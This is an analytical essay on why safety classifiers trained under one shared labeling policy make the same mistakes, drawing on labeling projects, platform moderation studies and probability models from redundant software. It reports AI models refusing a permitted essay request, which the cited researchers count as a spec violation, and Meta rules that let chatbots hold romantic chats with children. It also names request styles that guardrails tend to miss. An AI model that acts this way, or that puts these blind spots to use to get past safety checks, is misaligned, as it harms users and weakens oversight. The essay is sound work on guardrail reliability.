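Documents with similar categories can still conflict. Suppose a chatbot gives the correct opening hours of a polling station without a disclaimer. AILuminate counts unqualified voting information as a violation, but Llama Guard 4's election category covers only incorrect information. If the chatbot gives the wrong hours and warns that it may be mistaken, the verdicts reverse, because labelers following AILuminate check for a disclaimer and don't judge accuracy. A developer could discover this conflict by comparing labels made under the two documents. The comparison would be less useful for self-harm, where so much of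 the wording is the same.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) calls the taxonomies of existing datasets fragmented, because similar violations appear under different names and some datasets have no categories. To build a larger dataset called GuardZoo, the researchers took samples from nine datasets and merged the categories into 15. They then had three language models from different companies (Google, OpenAI and Anthropic) relabel everything under this one taxonomy. The new labels replaced whatever differences in judgment the original labels had preserved.

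Datasets can also share source text. *TRACE* (2026) lists the training data of many safety classifiers, including HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations from Anthropic, in its entries for the first three generations of Llama Guard and for Google's ShieldGemma. Aegis 2.0 also took prompts from HH-RLHF. If HH-RLHF contains few examples of some harm, writing separate labeling guidelines won't add more.

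### An audit built on the platform's own categories

Outside researchers can check a company's judgments without joining its labeling project, but they still need a definition of harm, and they may borrow one from that company.

Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, studied what TikTok shows users of different ages. They set up accounts in France, Italy and Sweden with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40, and collected 36,971 videos. Their taxonomy has 13 harm categories aligned with TikTok's Community Guidelines.

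For the audit, they briefed the human labelers on this taxonomy and included a short definition of each category in the instructions for the AI models that judged the videos. They also drew up search terms for seven of the categories. When the accounts searched TikTok for those terms, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had agreed best with the human labelers, judged 35–56% of the returned videos harmful.

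TikTok's guidelines are a reasonable standard for testing whether TikTok shows content that its own rules describe as harmful, but a poor one for finding harms that TikTok has overlooked. If a video was harmful in a way that no category covered, the instructions gave both labelers and models a reason to label it "not harmful".

Saffari and Pierri, however, had only TikTok's public guidelines and could not see its internal enforcement thresholds. They describe their labels as "guideline-grounded judgments rather than platform enforcement truth". Their labelers had to interpret the categories for themselves, and the two labelers for each country disagreed on whether a video was harmful in 59 of 300 cases overall. An outsider with a company's taxonomy but not its edge-case rulings can therefore still reach different verdicts on ambiguous items.

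MLCommons also tried a check that departs further from its own standard, selecting Brainstorm, a mental health laboratory at Stanford, to evaluate chatbot responses about suicide and self-harm. The project used psychiatric expertise to identify unacceptable responses that an average labeler might miss, and developed an alternative method that considers how strongly a user's prompt indicates suicidal thoughts. This check had a better chance of exposing an error in the standard's treatment of self-harm, although it was exploratory and covered only one of the twelve hazards.

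### How quality control spreads one reading

A shared guideline leaves some questions open, and labelers may at first answer them differently. Quality control then tends to replace their various answers with one.

The Aegis 2.0 project had about twelve labelers, who worked without seeing one another's labels. This arrangement kept one person's slip from influencing the others. But Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues also describe several ways in which the project's leads communicated a common interpretation:

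- Two or three times a week, the leads rechecked at least 15 of every 100 items that three labelers had completed. They sent each labeler corrections with brief explanations.
- They kept a regularly updated sheet of frequently asked questions with examples.
- They held mandatory group training every two weeks or as needed, often using common discrepancies as lessons.
- Between batches, they gave labelers at least one full working day to correct their own earlier labels.

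Suppose a labeler asks whether a ten-day fasting plan counts as self-harm, and a lead answers that it doesn't. Once the answer is on the shared sheet, all twelve labelers are likely to follow it, and some will go back and change labels that disagreed. This removes individual mistakes if the lead is right, but gives all twelve labelers the same mistake if the lead is wrong. If the developer sends its rulings to two separate teams, they affect both teams' labels in this way. Knight and Leveson similarly emailed clarifications to all their programmers.

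Despite quality control in the Aegis project, agreement between labelers reached only about 74%. Labelers could also influence the taxonomy by choosing "Other" for an unsafe item that fit no category and describing the hazard in their own words. These descriptions led to nine new categories, including malware and manipulation. This procedure can expose an omission in the taxonomy, as long as labelers recognize the item as harmful and have not been told to mark it safe.

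Test questions can spread an interpretation of the policy before labeling starts. Project leads mix items with known answers into the work, or give them to applicants, and may retrain or drop people who score poorly. If the answer key marks the fasting plan as safe, a labeler who considers it dangerous loses a point. When two teams must pass the same test, the developer selects both for agreement with the key. Knight and Leveson varied their acceptance tests to avoid filtering out shared faults. A common labeling test can also filter out shared errors if its key is right, but errors in the key can spread to both teams.

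A test's effect on labelers depends on how difficult its questions are. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, selected three labelers for each of three dialects after three pilot rounds. The labelers matched the known answers on 98.3% of test items on average, but on comments they saw twice, they matched their own earlier labels only 93.4% of the time. This gap suggests that the test items were clearer than the ordinary ones. Such a test can catch careless labelers, but it will rarely teach anyone how to resolve an ambiguous clause. Test questions drawn from past disputes would have a much stronger effect.

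In adjudication, labelers or their supervisors settle a disputed item and record a single answer. Saffari and Pierri's labelers resolved all 59 of their disagreements in joint sessions, and the final reference set has one verdict per video. Anyone who trains or tests a model on that set can't tell from the verdicts that a fifth of them were once disputed. AILuminate's majority vote hides disagreement in the same way when two raters outvote a third. A developer that keeps the original votes can still look for policy clauses that labelers disagreed about.

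### What a 95% agreement threshold does

Some projects go further and reject work until labelers agree. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) used this method in *CaseLaw* to build MFO-RedNotes, a dataset of 50,000 posts from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu about antagonism between men and women. Twenty senior moderators assigned each post to one of four risk levels under a policy written by content-safety experts.

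The moderators submitted their labels in five rounds. In each round, a random 10% of the labels went through double-blind review. The project accepted a batch only if agreement exceeded 95%. Otherwise, the moderators relabeled the posts until it did.

A simple calculation shows how such a threshold affects an ambiguous clause. Suppose the clause applies to a share *a* of the posts in a batch and has two readings, and a fraction *p* of moderators follow the first. Two moderators chosen at random will disagree on

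*a* × 2*p*(1 − *p*)

of the batch, assuming they agree on everything else.

| Posts under the clause | Moderators' readings | Disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 50% / 50% | 6.0% | Rejected |
| 12% | 90% / 10% | about 2.2% | Accepted |
| 12% | 10% / 90% | about 2.2% | Accepted |
| 8% | 50% / 50% | 4.0% | Accepted |

The evenly divided moderators have to relabel the batch, and they can pass by agreeing on either reading, whether or not it is correct. They can continue to disagree about a rarer clause, since even an equal split over 8% of posts doesn't cause enough disagreement to fail the batch. The threshold thus enforces a single reading mainly where a clause affects many posts, where a mistaken reading would also do the most damage.

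Rejecting a batch can be useful if someone then asks what the clause was meant to prevent. But the moderators' immediate task is to agree, and the easiest way to do that is to adopt the reading that most of them, or the most senior ones, already hold.

Lu and colleagues' dataset also illustrates that high agreement between labelers doesn't test the policy they share. To simulate a policy change, experts wrote four exemptions, including one for emotions that aren't hostile, such as frustration about not finding a partner, and one for factual discussion of a single individual. Posts that met an exemption moved to a lower risk level. This changed 10,000 of the 50,000 labels, although the posts stayed the same.

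If the revised policy is better, a fifth of the labels under the original policy were policy errors. That is four times the rate of disagreement the review would have allowed, but moderators who applied the original policy correctly would have agreed on every one of those labels. The researchers designed the change to test how well classifiers adapt, so the figure is not an estimate of how often real policies are wrong.

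### From agreed labels to a classifier

Developers can introduce another shared reading when they turn labels into training data. Aegis 2.0 let labelers mark unclear items "Needs Caution", but Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues converted all of these labels to "safe" for the paper's experiments. A developer that converted two teams' labels this way would train both classifiers on the same answer for every item that both teams had marked unclear.

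The Aegis labelers judged whole conversations, so the project needed separate labels for the chatbots' responses. For unsafe conversations, a "jury" of three language models labeled the response safe or unsafe. The researchers chose the models and their instructions by how well the resulting labels correlated with those of WildGuard, an existing safety classifier. WildGuard's license prevented them from using it directly, but its labels influenced the new dataset. Anyone who used Aegis 2.0 as an independent check on WildGuard would overestimate their independence.

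Correcting a policy does not correct a classifier that has already learned one reading of it. In Lu and colleagues' tests, a model fine-tuned on moderation labels had a precision of 77.2%, averaged over the four risk levels. Precision is the share of posts assigned to a level that belong there. After the policy changed, the model's precision fell to 65.1%.

Their own system, CaseLaw, is easier to update. It finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of past decisions and labels the new post by a vote among those that are similar enough. When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected decisions, and the system needs no retraining. Its average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%. But Lu and colleagues warn that many nearly identical cases can amplify correlated labeling errors and dominate the vote. If moderators had decided most of the 16 cases by following one mistaken ruling,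 the system would probably repeat the mistake.

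## Four kinds of policy fault and the label errors they produce

Comparing two teams' labels shows a developer where the teams disagree but not which labels are wrong. How much the comparison reveals about the policy depends on the kind of fault. The software experiments pointed to three kinds, which are cases that a specification omits, cases it describes ambiguously, and cases it describes clearly but people get wrong anyway. A content policy can also state a clear but mistaken rule, a fourth kind of fault that the launch interceptor experiments could not have detected.

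Omissions and mistaken rules lead to policy errors, while a clear clause that is hard to apply leads to application errors. An ambiguous clause can lead to either, because nobody can tell whether a label follows it until somebody decides what the clause means.

### The policy omits a harm

OpenAI's standard safety tests for new models long covered suicide and self-harm, but not other mental health emergencies or unhealthy emotional attachment to the chatbot. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that the tests would cover both, and OpenAI created new test sets for them. The company also ran two versions of its GPT-5 model on challenging conversations and used automated graders to check how often the responses followed its guidelines.

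| Subject | Already in the standard tests? | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Yes | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | No | 27% | 92% |
| Emotional reliance | No | 50% | 97% |

The August model did much worse on the two subjects that the standard tests had left out. The omission may not explain the whole gap, since the three sets of conversations could differ in difficulty. OpenAI used its guidelines both to teach the October model and to grade it, so the high scores show that the model learned the guidelines but don't show whether the guidelines are right.

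This kind of omission can be very hard to detect from the labels. Suppose a user writes that she has stopped seeing her friends because the chatbot understands her better, and the chatbot replies that it will always be there for her. If the policy lists suicide and self-harm but not emotional reliance, careful labelers will probably mark the reply "safe", because safety policies mostly list what is disallowed and allow everything else. Oesterling and colleagues used the same default in their models of annotators, reasoning that it is easier to list what makes a text unsafe than everything that makes it safe. Labelers who follow this default agree with one another and with the other team.

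Labelers disagree about a harm the policy omits only if some of them depart from the default, as the PODS programmers did when they filled gaps in their requirements differently. The "Other" option in the Aegis 2.0 project let labelers do this openly. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues found that their classifier separated safe from unsafe content better when its instructions included the categories that came out of this option. They attribute the improvement to harms such as phishing and malware, which appear in the WildGuardMix dataset but not among the original core categories.

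An omission can also occur in the rules that put a policy into practice. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) studied Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels. Bluesky sends images to a commercial classifier, which scores them for about a hundred visual concepts, and fixed rules convert some of those scores into labels. The researchers found the most similar unlabeled post for each of 336 images that Bluesky had labeled. They then ran the unlabeled posts through the public version of Bluesky's rules, which had reproduced 93% of the original labels.

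The rules flagged 47 of the unlabeled posts. Two annotators judged that 36 of the other 289 were unsafe. In 22 of these, a relevant score had come close to the threshold. In the other 14, the classifier had given a high score to some concept, most often "suggestive", that no rule used. Copies of this system would all miss the same 14 posts and agree perfectly. The annotators could find them because they looked at the images instead of the rules' output. But some of the 14 may not be oversights, because Bluesky may have left suggestive images out of its rules on purpose.

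Harmful posts can go unlabeled for reasons other than a fault in the policy. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, Singh and colleagues found 27 harmful ones, and Bluesky had labeled only six of them. Seventeen of the 21 missed posts belonged to categories that Bluesky leaves to human moderators. Those moderators mostly review what users report, so they probably never saw the 17 posts.

### The policy states a clear rule that is wrong

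In August 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that Meta confirmed was authentic. According to the Reuters story, carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable chatbot behavior when building and training the company's AI products.

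The document allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", although it prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. It banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people based on protected characteristics, such as a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It also allowed false stories about real people if the chatbot acknowledged that they were untrue. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it.

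Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the examples involving children were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had raised. The Decoder (2025) later reported that Meta had changed its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers and conversations about self-harm.

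Meta said the conversations described in the passages about children should never have been allowed, which provides an outside standard for calling those rules mistaken. Meta did not comment on the passage about race, so calling it an error relies on someone else's judgment. Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' speech rules at Stanford Law School, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow such material. She distinguished between a company letting a user post something and the company's own system producing it.

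It is also unclear how the passages came to be written. Common Dreams relayed another Reuters report in which current and former employees said the document reflected Meta's emphasis on increasing engagement with its chatbots. If so, the passages were more than drafting mistakes, and a second team under the same managers might have written something similar.

Two labeling teams using such a document would probably both label a romantic reply to a child "acceptable", because the reply would fit a clause and resemble a worked example. Quality control would count a dissenting labeler's answer as a mistake. This is only an inference, since the Reuters story does not connect the passages to any particular labels.

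In this case, the correction came from outside Meta. Senator Edward Markey complained in a letter to the company that it had not revised the rules until Reuters made them public. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every draft of the standards, the classifier specifications, and the guidelines for evaluators. An investigator would need those documents to tell whether a mistaken rule had affected the labels.

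Wrong rules can also be trivial. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analyzes five years of public logs from 24 Reddit communities, with 4.3 million decisions to remove or approve content. Volunteers moderate these communities with the help of bots, some of which remove any comment that contains a listed string of letters. Two bots made errors by following their rules exactly. One, enforcing a ban on transgender topics, searched for "tren" and removed a comment that contained "entrenched". The other removed a comment as racist because its author had jokingly called himself a "europoor".

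Human moderators caught these mistakes because they read the comments instead of matching letters. In 93% of the disputed cases that began with a bot and ended with a human, the bot removed the content and a human then immediately approved it. It is unclear what share of all disputes these cases make up, because the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. Bots were involved in 46% of the disputed actions, yet 87% of the disputed sequences start with a bot and end with a human.

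Some bad filters cause no disputes. In some communities, bots removed comments for containing "idiot" even when the commenters were describing themselves, and moderators rarely reversed those removals. The logs look the same whether the moderators wanted a strict rule or were not checking the removals.

### A clause allows two readings

Ambiguity can produce either a great deal of disagreement or none. Suppose 100 items fall under an ambiguous clause, and 30% of labelers read it in a way its drafters did not intend. Each team gives every item to three labelers chosen at random and takes a majority vote. The chance that at least two of the three follow the unintended reading is

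3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216.

Each team therefore mislabels about 22 of the 100 items. The teams disagree on about 34 and are both wrong on about five, so comparing their labels would quickly draw attention to the clause. But if a project lead tells everyone to use the unintended reading, both teams mislabel all 100 items and never disagree.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for ambiguities by generating more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. The researchers had twelve language models answer each request and scored every answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each of the two values. They measured disagreement by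 the standard deviation of these scores.

They then had three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave. An answer failed if most of the judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five answers failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. Some of these failures came from contradictions in the Model Spec, which tells models to assume that users have good intentions but also to withhold dangerous information. If a request has both legitimate and dangerous uses, a model breaks one of these principles whether it answers or refuses.

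The three judges were in much the same position as labelers who share a guideline, and they often disagreed. Each pair agreed on 68–77% of the 5,000 answers. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among several raters and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.42.

One request was for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided it. The judge o3 found no false statements in the answer and accepted it. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected the answer as inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. The Model Spec requires accuracy but doesn't specify whether omissions alone can make an answer inaccurate.

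Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these disagreements to differences in interpretation, but some reflect a difference in how strict the judges were overall. Claude flagged 48.1% of the answers and o3 flagged 35.5%, so they had to disagree on at least 12.6% of answers, and they disagreed on 32.5%.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) explains that part of the motivation for such tests is the substantial discretion annotators have over which answers to rank higher when principles conflict or lack detail. The tests also found a problem in a case without disagreement, where all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation of the Model Spec, which tells models to present perspectives from across the range of opinion, but one could defend the refusals by citing the spec's demand for factual accuracy. Anyone who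 looked only for disagreement would have missed this conflict between the two instructions.

This method also cannot detect a rule that is clear but wrong, because the judges treated the Model Spec as the standard. They would have passed an answer that followed a mistaken rule.

#### Working out what each annotator's rules are

Once labelers disagree, the developer needs to know why. Oesterling and colleagues infer each annotator's rules from the labels alone, without asking for explanations:

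1. A language model lists the words and phrases in a dataset that bear on safety. After merging similar ones, the researchers had 483 concepts for BeaverTails, such as "ammunition".
2. Software marks which concepts are present in each text, without judging whether they are harmful there.
3. For each annotator, the researchers fit a simple model that predicts "unsafe" from the concepts. One version adds up weights, and another uses short rules of the form "unsafe if A and B are present, or if C is".
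4. They compare the models to find rules that one annotator follows and another doesn't.

The researchers first tested the method on BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, with five language models as the annotators. The simple models predicted 71–83% of the annotators' labels correctly, though the paper's abstract gives a figure above 80%, which holds for only some annotators. In another test, they told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference.

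The evidence about why people disagree comes from the human ratings in DICES. Oesterling and colleagues compared each person's rules with those of a model fitted to the experts' labels. Some annotators had marked harmless responses unsafe because the user had said something harmful. The researchers call this an operational failure, since the task was to judge only the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts considered these questions safe, but the policy did not say how to treat them, so the researchers classed this as policy ambiguity.

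The third cause is value pluralism, meaning that people disagree about what is harmful. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial annotators considered this unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it. In another, a response about tea for a cough could pass for medical advice. Annotators with college degrees objected to it, while those with less education labeled it safe.

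Ambiguity and pluralism can be hard to separate, as the researchers acknowledge. When individual annotators objected to a chatbot changing the subject, the researchers attributed it to an ambiguous policy, but when the objection divided age groups, they treated it as a difference in values. They also acknowledge that their method shows what annotators disagree about, but not why. The distinction still matters because better instructions can correct a misunderstanding of the task, but to clarify a clause on which people's values differ, the developer has to choose whose values to follow.

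#### When everyone adopts the same reading

Moderators can settle on a reading broader than the written policy, as appears to have happened at Bluesky. The network defines its "intolerant" label as "discrimination against protected groups". Singh and colleagues sorted the posts with this label into clusters by similarity. Many clusters fit the definition, including attacks on Muslims and on transgender people, but others consisted of insults aimed at Donald Trump, his supporters or politicians of both parties. The researchers conclude that moderators often apply labels more broadly than the written definitions.

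Political supporters are not an obvious protected group, but many of the political posts used a slur for people with intellectual disabilities, and the moderators may have been responding to that. Two teams trained in this practice would agree on such posts. A new team with only the one-line definition might label them differently, which would show that the practice no longer matched the definition.

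### The clause is clear but hard to apply

A rule against trolling, or posting to provoke people, is easy to understand, but to apply it a moderator has to infer someone's intent from a few lines of text. On Reddit, trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases for which moderators gave a reason, but only 5% of the undisputed ones. Rules about formatting, such as limits on length, accounted for about 11% of undisputed cases and caused few disputes. Overall, Alipour and colleagues found that 13.5% of all actions were disputed.

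Their data also help separate hard cases from bad rules. They trained a model to predict the final decision and measured how much the text of each comment improved the prediction. The text helped less when two humans had disagreed than when a human decision was undisputed, and it helped more when a human had corrected a bot. Apparently, the bots made mistakes on easy comments because their rules were crude, while the humans disagreed about comments that were hard to judge.

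The researchers also asked six language models, all since superseded, to decide the cases using each community's rules. They scored the models by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over approvals and removals. The best model, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.59 where a human had corrected a bot, but only about 0.51 where humans had disagreed. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on an evenly balanced set.

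That model also scored about 0.51 on undisputed cases that involved a bot. A low score may therefore mean that the reason for a decision lay outside the comment, perhaps in the surrounding thread. Two labeling teams that see only the comment lack the same information and may both guess wrong.

Items that nearly every labeler misjudges are the hardest to find by comparing labels. If 90% of labelers misjudge an item, two labelers chosen at random will agree on the wrong answer 81% of the time.

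The difficulty on Bluesky was also concentrated in certain labels. Annotators reviewed 1,000 posts that the network had labeled as harmful and agreed that 83.7% of them were. They confirmed all 111 posts labeled "porn", but only 67% of those labeled "intolerant" and 51% of those labeled "rude". Almost all the "rude" posts were replies, and the annotators had not seen the original posts. Bluesky's moderators may have had that context, so some of the apparent errors could be the annotators' own.

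Missing context probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. For the "intolerant" and "threat" labels, annotators agreed with Bluesky slightly more often on replies than on original posts, though the samples of original posts were small. Bluesky's definition of "rude" also requires a post to lack a "constructive purpose", which people can interpret differently. Showing annotators the full thread would help to distinguish missing context from an unclear definition. If they then agreed, the posts had been hard to judge without the thread. If they understood the exchange in the same way but still disagreed about the label, the definition would need work.

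Experts also find some cases hard. When psychiatrists and psychologists rated chatbot responses to serious mental health situations for OpenAI, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so training labelers to the level of clinicians would not eliminate disagreement.

Experienced people may still do better. Reddit moderators who reversed another moderator's decision had served an average of 51 days longer than the moderator they reversed. But Alipour and colleagues treated the last decision in each case as correct, so this difference doesn't establish that the longer-serving moderators were right. They suggest sending ambiguous cases to several moderators or to more experienced ones.

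The table sets out what each fault looks like in the labels and how a developer might respond.

| Fault | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The policy omits a harm | Agreement on "allowed"; perhaps some items that labelers mark "Other" | Let labelers describe harms that fit no category; have people who don't use the list search the allowed items |
| A clear rule is wrong | High agreement; objections that quality control counts as mistakes; reversals by people who don't follow the rule | Have outsiders check the rule against its purpose, then correct it and relabel the affected items |
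| A clause allows two readings | Disagreement concentrated on one clause if labelers decide alone; none if they all adopt the same reading | Decide what the clause should prevent, then reword it and add examples |
| A clear clause is hard to apply | Errors and disputes concentrated on certain items, such as suspected trolling; agreement on items that fool nearly everyone | Provide the surrounding context and worked examples; send difficult items to several experienced labelers |

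## A probability model with the policy as a common influence

Two teams can miss the same harmful item because their shared policy is wrong or because the item is hard for almost anyone. Separate policies could help only with the first cause, so a developer needs to know how much each cause contributes. Software researchers developed a probability model of coincident failures in three steps, the last of which covers anything the teams share, including the wording of their specification.

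The model was built for programs, but according to Littlewood and colleagues, very similar mathematics describes how likely different people are to make the same mistakes on the same task. To apply it to labeling, suppose each team's classifier reproduces the team's judgments exactly and a flag from either classifier blocks an item.

### Some items are harder than others

Nobody can predict exactly which program a programmer will write, so *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) treats each program as a random draw from the programs that people might write to the same specification. Similarly, a developer who hires a labeling team draws one set of judgments from all those that such a team might produce.

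The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a team drawn in this way misses item x. If 100 such teams labeled a request and 70 missed it, its difficulty would be about 0.7. The value depends on both the request and how the teams work, so better training could lower it.

Let X be an item chosen at random from the harmful items that users submit. Its difficulty, θ(X), varies with the choice. If the teams work in complete isolation, they err independently on any particular item, and both miss it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all items gives

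P(both miss) = mean[θ(X)²] = (mean[θ(X)])² + Var[θ(X)].

The squared mean is the rate at which both teams would miss an item if their errors were independent. Var is the variance, the average of the squares minus the square of the average. It measures how much difficulty differs between items and is never negative. Suppose each team never misses an item in the easier half and has a 20% chance of missing each item in the harder half. Each team misses 10% overall, so independence predicts that both will miss 1%. But both miss 4% of the harder half, which is 2% of all items.

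A small difference in difficulty doubled the coincident errors, and a large one can increase them far more. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with four possible programs and five inputs. One input accounts for 99% of use, and no program fails on it, while the difficulty of the other four inputs ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two such programs fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

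Eckhardt and Lee proved that isolated teams fail independently only if all items, except those that practically never occur, are equally difficult. Otherwise, one team's miss is evidence that the item is hard, which makes it more likely that the other team missed it too.

Their analysis also covers systems that follow the majority of several versions, and the same reasoning applies to teams of labelers who vote. If each of three labelers has an 80% chance of missing an item, the majority misses it about 90% of the time, so voting makes the result worse on items that most labelers miss.

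### Teams that find different items hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. In software, a manager might require different programming languages or testing techniques. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA for team A and θB for team B, and the result becomes

P(both miss) = mean[θA(X)] × mean[θB(X)] + Cov[θA(X), θB(X)].

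Cov is the covariance, which is the average of the products minus the product of the averages. It is positive if the teams tend to find the same items hard and negative if one team's hard items tend to be easy for the other. Suppose team A misses 20% of one half of the items and none of the rest, while team B does the reverse. Each team misses 10% of all items, but they never miss the same one. In theory, two teams can therefore share fewer errors than they would if their errors were independent.

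There is little evidence of negative correlation in practice. Littlewood and colleagues report a positive correlation in the data from the Knight and Leveson experiment. The correlation was negative in another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues consider that case rather contrived. They currently see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

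### Adding the shared policy

Both models assume that the teams work in isolation once the developer has chosen their methods. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) drops that assumption and adds common influences, meaning anything uncertain in advance that affects how both versions are made. Its examples include the wording of a specification and any errors in it, later clarifications, and the choice of test cases.

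For labeling, let E be the wording of the shared policy, considered before anyone has written it. Different drafters, or the same drafter on a different day, might produce different wordings. Write θA(x; E) for the probability that team A misses item x under wording E, and θA(x) for the average of that probability over all the wordings that might result. Salako and Strigini found that

P(both miss) = mean[θA(X)] × mean[θB(X)] + Cov[θA(X), θB(X)] + mean[Cov(θA(X; E), θB(X; E) | X)].

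The vertical bar means "given". The last term, called the wording term, is the covariance between the teams' chances of missing a single item as the wording varies, averaged over all items. The covariance before it, called the difficulty term, measures how far the teams find the same items hard on average across wordings.

Consider a single request that turns on an ambiguous clause. Half of all possible drafts get the clause wrong, and a team misses the request 90% of the time under a wrong draft and 10% under a right one. Each team's average is 50%, so with separately written drafts both would miss the request 25% of the time. With one shared draft, they both miss it with probability

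0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41.

The covariance for this request is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. If team A misses the request, there is a 90% chance that the shared draft was wrong, so team B's chance of missing it rises from 50% to 82%.

A common influence can also make coincident errors less likely. Suppose an editor writes both readings of the clause and gives each team a different one at random. Each team has an even chance of getting the wrong reading, but they can't both get it, so both miss the request only 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time. Salako and Strigini mention a similar rule for two teams of programmers, who could choose any algorithms as long as the teams chose different ones.

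### A worked example

Suppose the harmful items that users submit fall into the four groups below. All the figures are invented.

| Harmful items | Share of items | Chance that a team misses one |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests for dangerous help | 90% | 2% |
| Dose requests presented as fiction, which turn on one clause | 6% | 90% if the draft is wrong, 10% if it is right |
| Dangerous requests split over several messages | 2% | 80% |
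| Dangerous requests in slang | 2% | 20% |

Half of all possible drafts get the fiction clause wrong, so a team misses half of those requests on average. The split requests and the slang are hard for reasons unrelated to the policy's wording. Each team's overall miss rate is

0.90 × 0.02 + 0.06 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.068, or 6.8%.

If the teams' errors were independent, both would miss 0.068² = 0.46% of harmful items. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of harmful items that the model predicts both teams will miss.

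| Arrangement | Plain | Fiction clause | Split or slang | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared draft | 0.90 × 0.02² = 0.04% | 0.06 × 0.41 = 2.46% | 0.02 × 0.8² + 0.02 × 0.2² = 1.36% | 3.86% |
| Two separate drafts | 0.04% | 0.06 × 0.25 = 1.50% | 1.36% | 2.90% |
| Separate drafts and a different method for team B | 0.04% | 1.50% | 0.04 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64% | 2.18% |

In the last row, team B reads whole conversations, so it misses only 20% of split requests, but its members know little slang, so they miss 80% of requests that use it. The team's overall miss rate is still 6.8%.

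With one shared draft, the rate of coincident misses in the model is 3.856%, made up of 0.462% from independence, 2.434% from difficulty and 0.960% from wording. Separate drafts remove the wording term, which reduces coincident misses by a quarter to 2.90%, still about six times the rate expected under independence. More than half of that remainder comes from the fiction clause, because two people who write the clause separately will both get it wrong a quarter of the time.

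These totals are averages over all the drafts that might result. A developer who uses one shared draft will get one of two outcomes. If the draft is right, both teams miss 1.46% of harmful items, and if it is wrong, they both miss 6.26%. Separate drafts make a mixed outcome possible:

| Drafts | Both teams miss | Probability with one shared draft | Probability with two separate drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
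| Right for both teams | 1.46% | 50% | 25% |
| Right for one team only | 1.94% | 0% | 50% |
| Wrong for both teams | 6.26% | 50% | 25% |

Compared with a shared draft, separate drafts halve the chances of both the worst and the best outcome. A developer who must keep coincident misses below 2% has a 75% chance of success with separate drafts and a 50% chance with a shared one. If the limit is 1.5%, the chance is 25% with separate drafts and 50% with a shared one, even though the shared draft has a higher average rate of coincident misses. Littlewood and colleagues warn that the design with the better average may be less likely to meet a particular requirement.

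Once the developer has written a policy and knows how it treats the fiction clause, its wording is no longer uncertain, so the wording term becomes zero. But the teams miss as many items as before. If the policy is wrong, its effect now appears as difficulty, because dose requests presented as fiction are hard items for every team that uses it. Salako and Strigini point out that whether two teams count as independent depends on what one treats as uncertain. For a developer deciding whether to commission a second draft, the useful comparison is between all the drafts that might result.

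### Items that every draft gets wrong

The fiction clause was a favorable case for separate drafts, since drafters were evenly divided on it. In general, if a proportion *p* of possible drafts get a clause wrong, separate drafts reduce coincident misses by

(share of items under the clause) × *p*(1 − *p*) × (difference in miss rates)².

For the fiction clause, the reduction is 0.06 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.96%. If 90% of drafters got the clause wrong, the reduction would be 0.35%. If all of them did, it would be zero, because a second draft would repeat the mistake in the first.

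Suppose 2% of harmful items involve a harm that no drafter thinks to include, and both teams always mark these items "allowed". Emotional reliance on a chatbot might once have been such a harm. If these unanticipated items replace some of the plain requests, each team misses 8.76% of harmful items instead of 6.8%.

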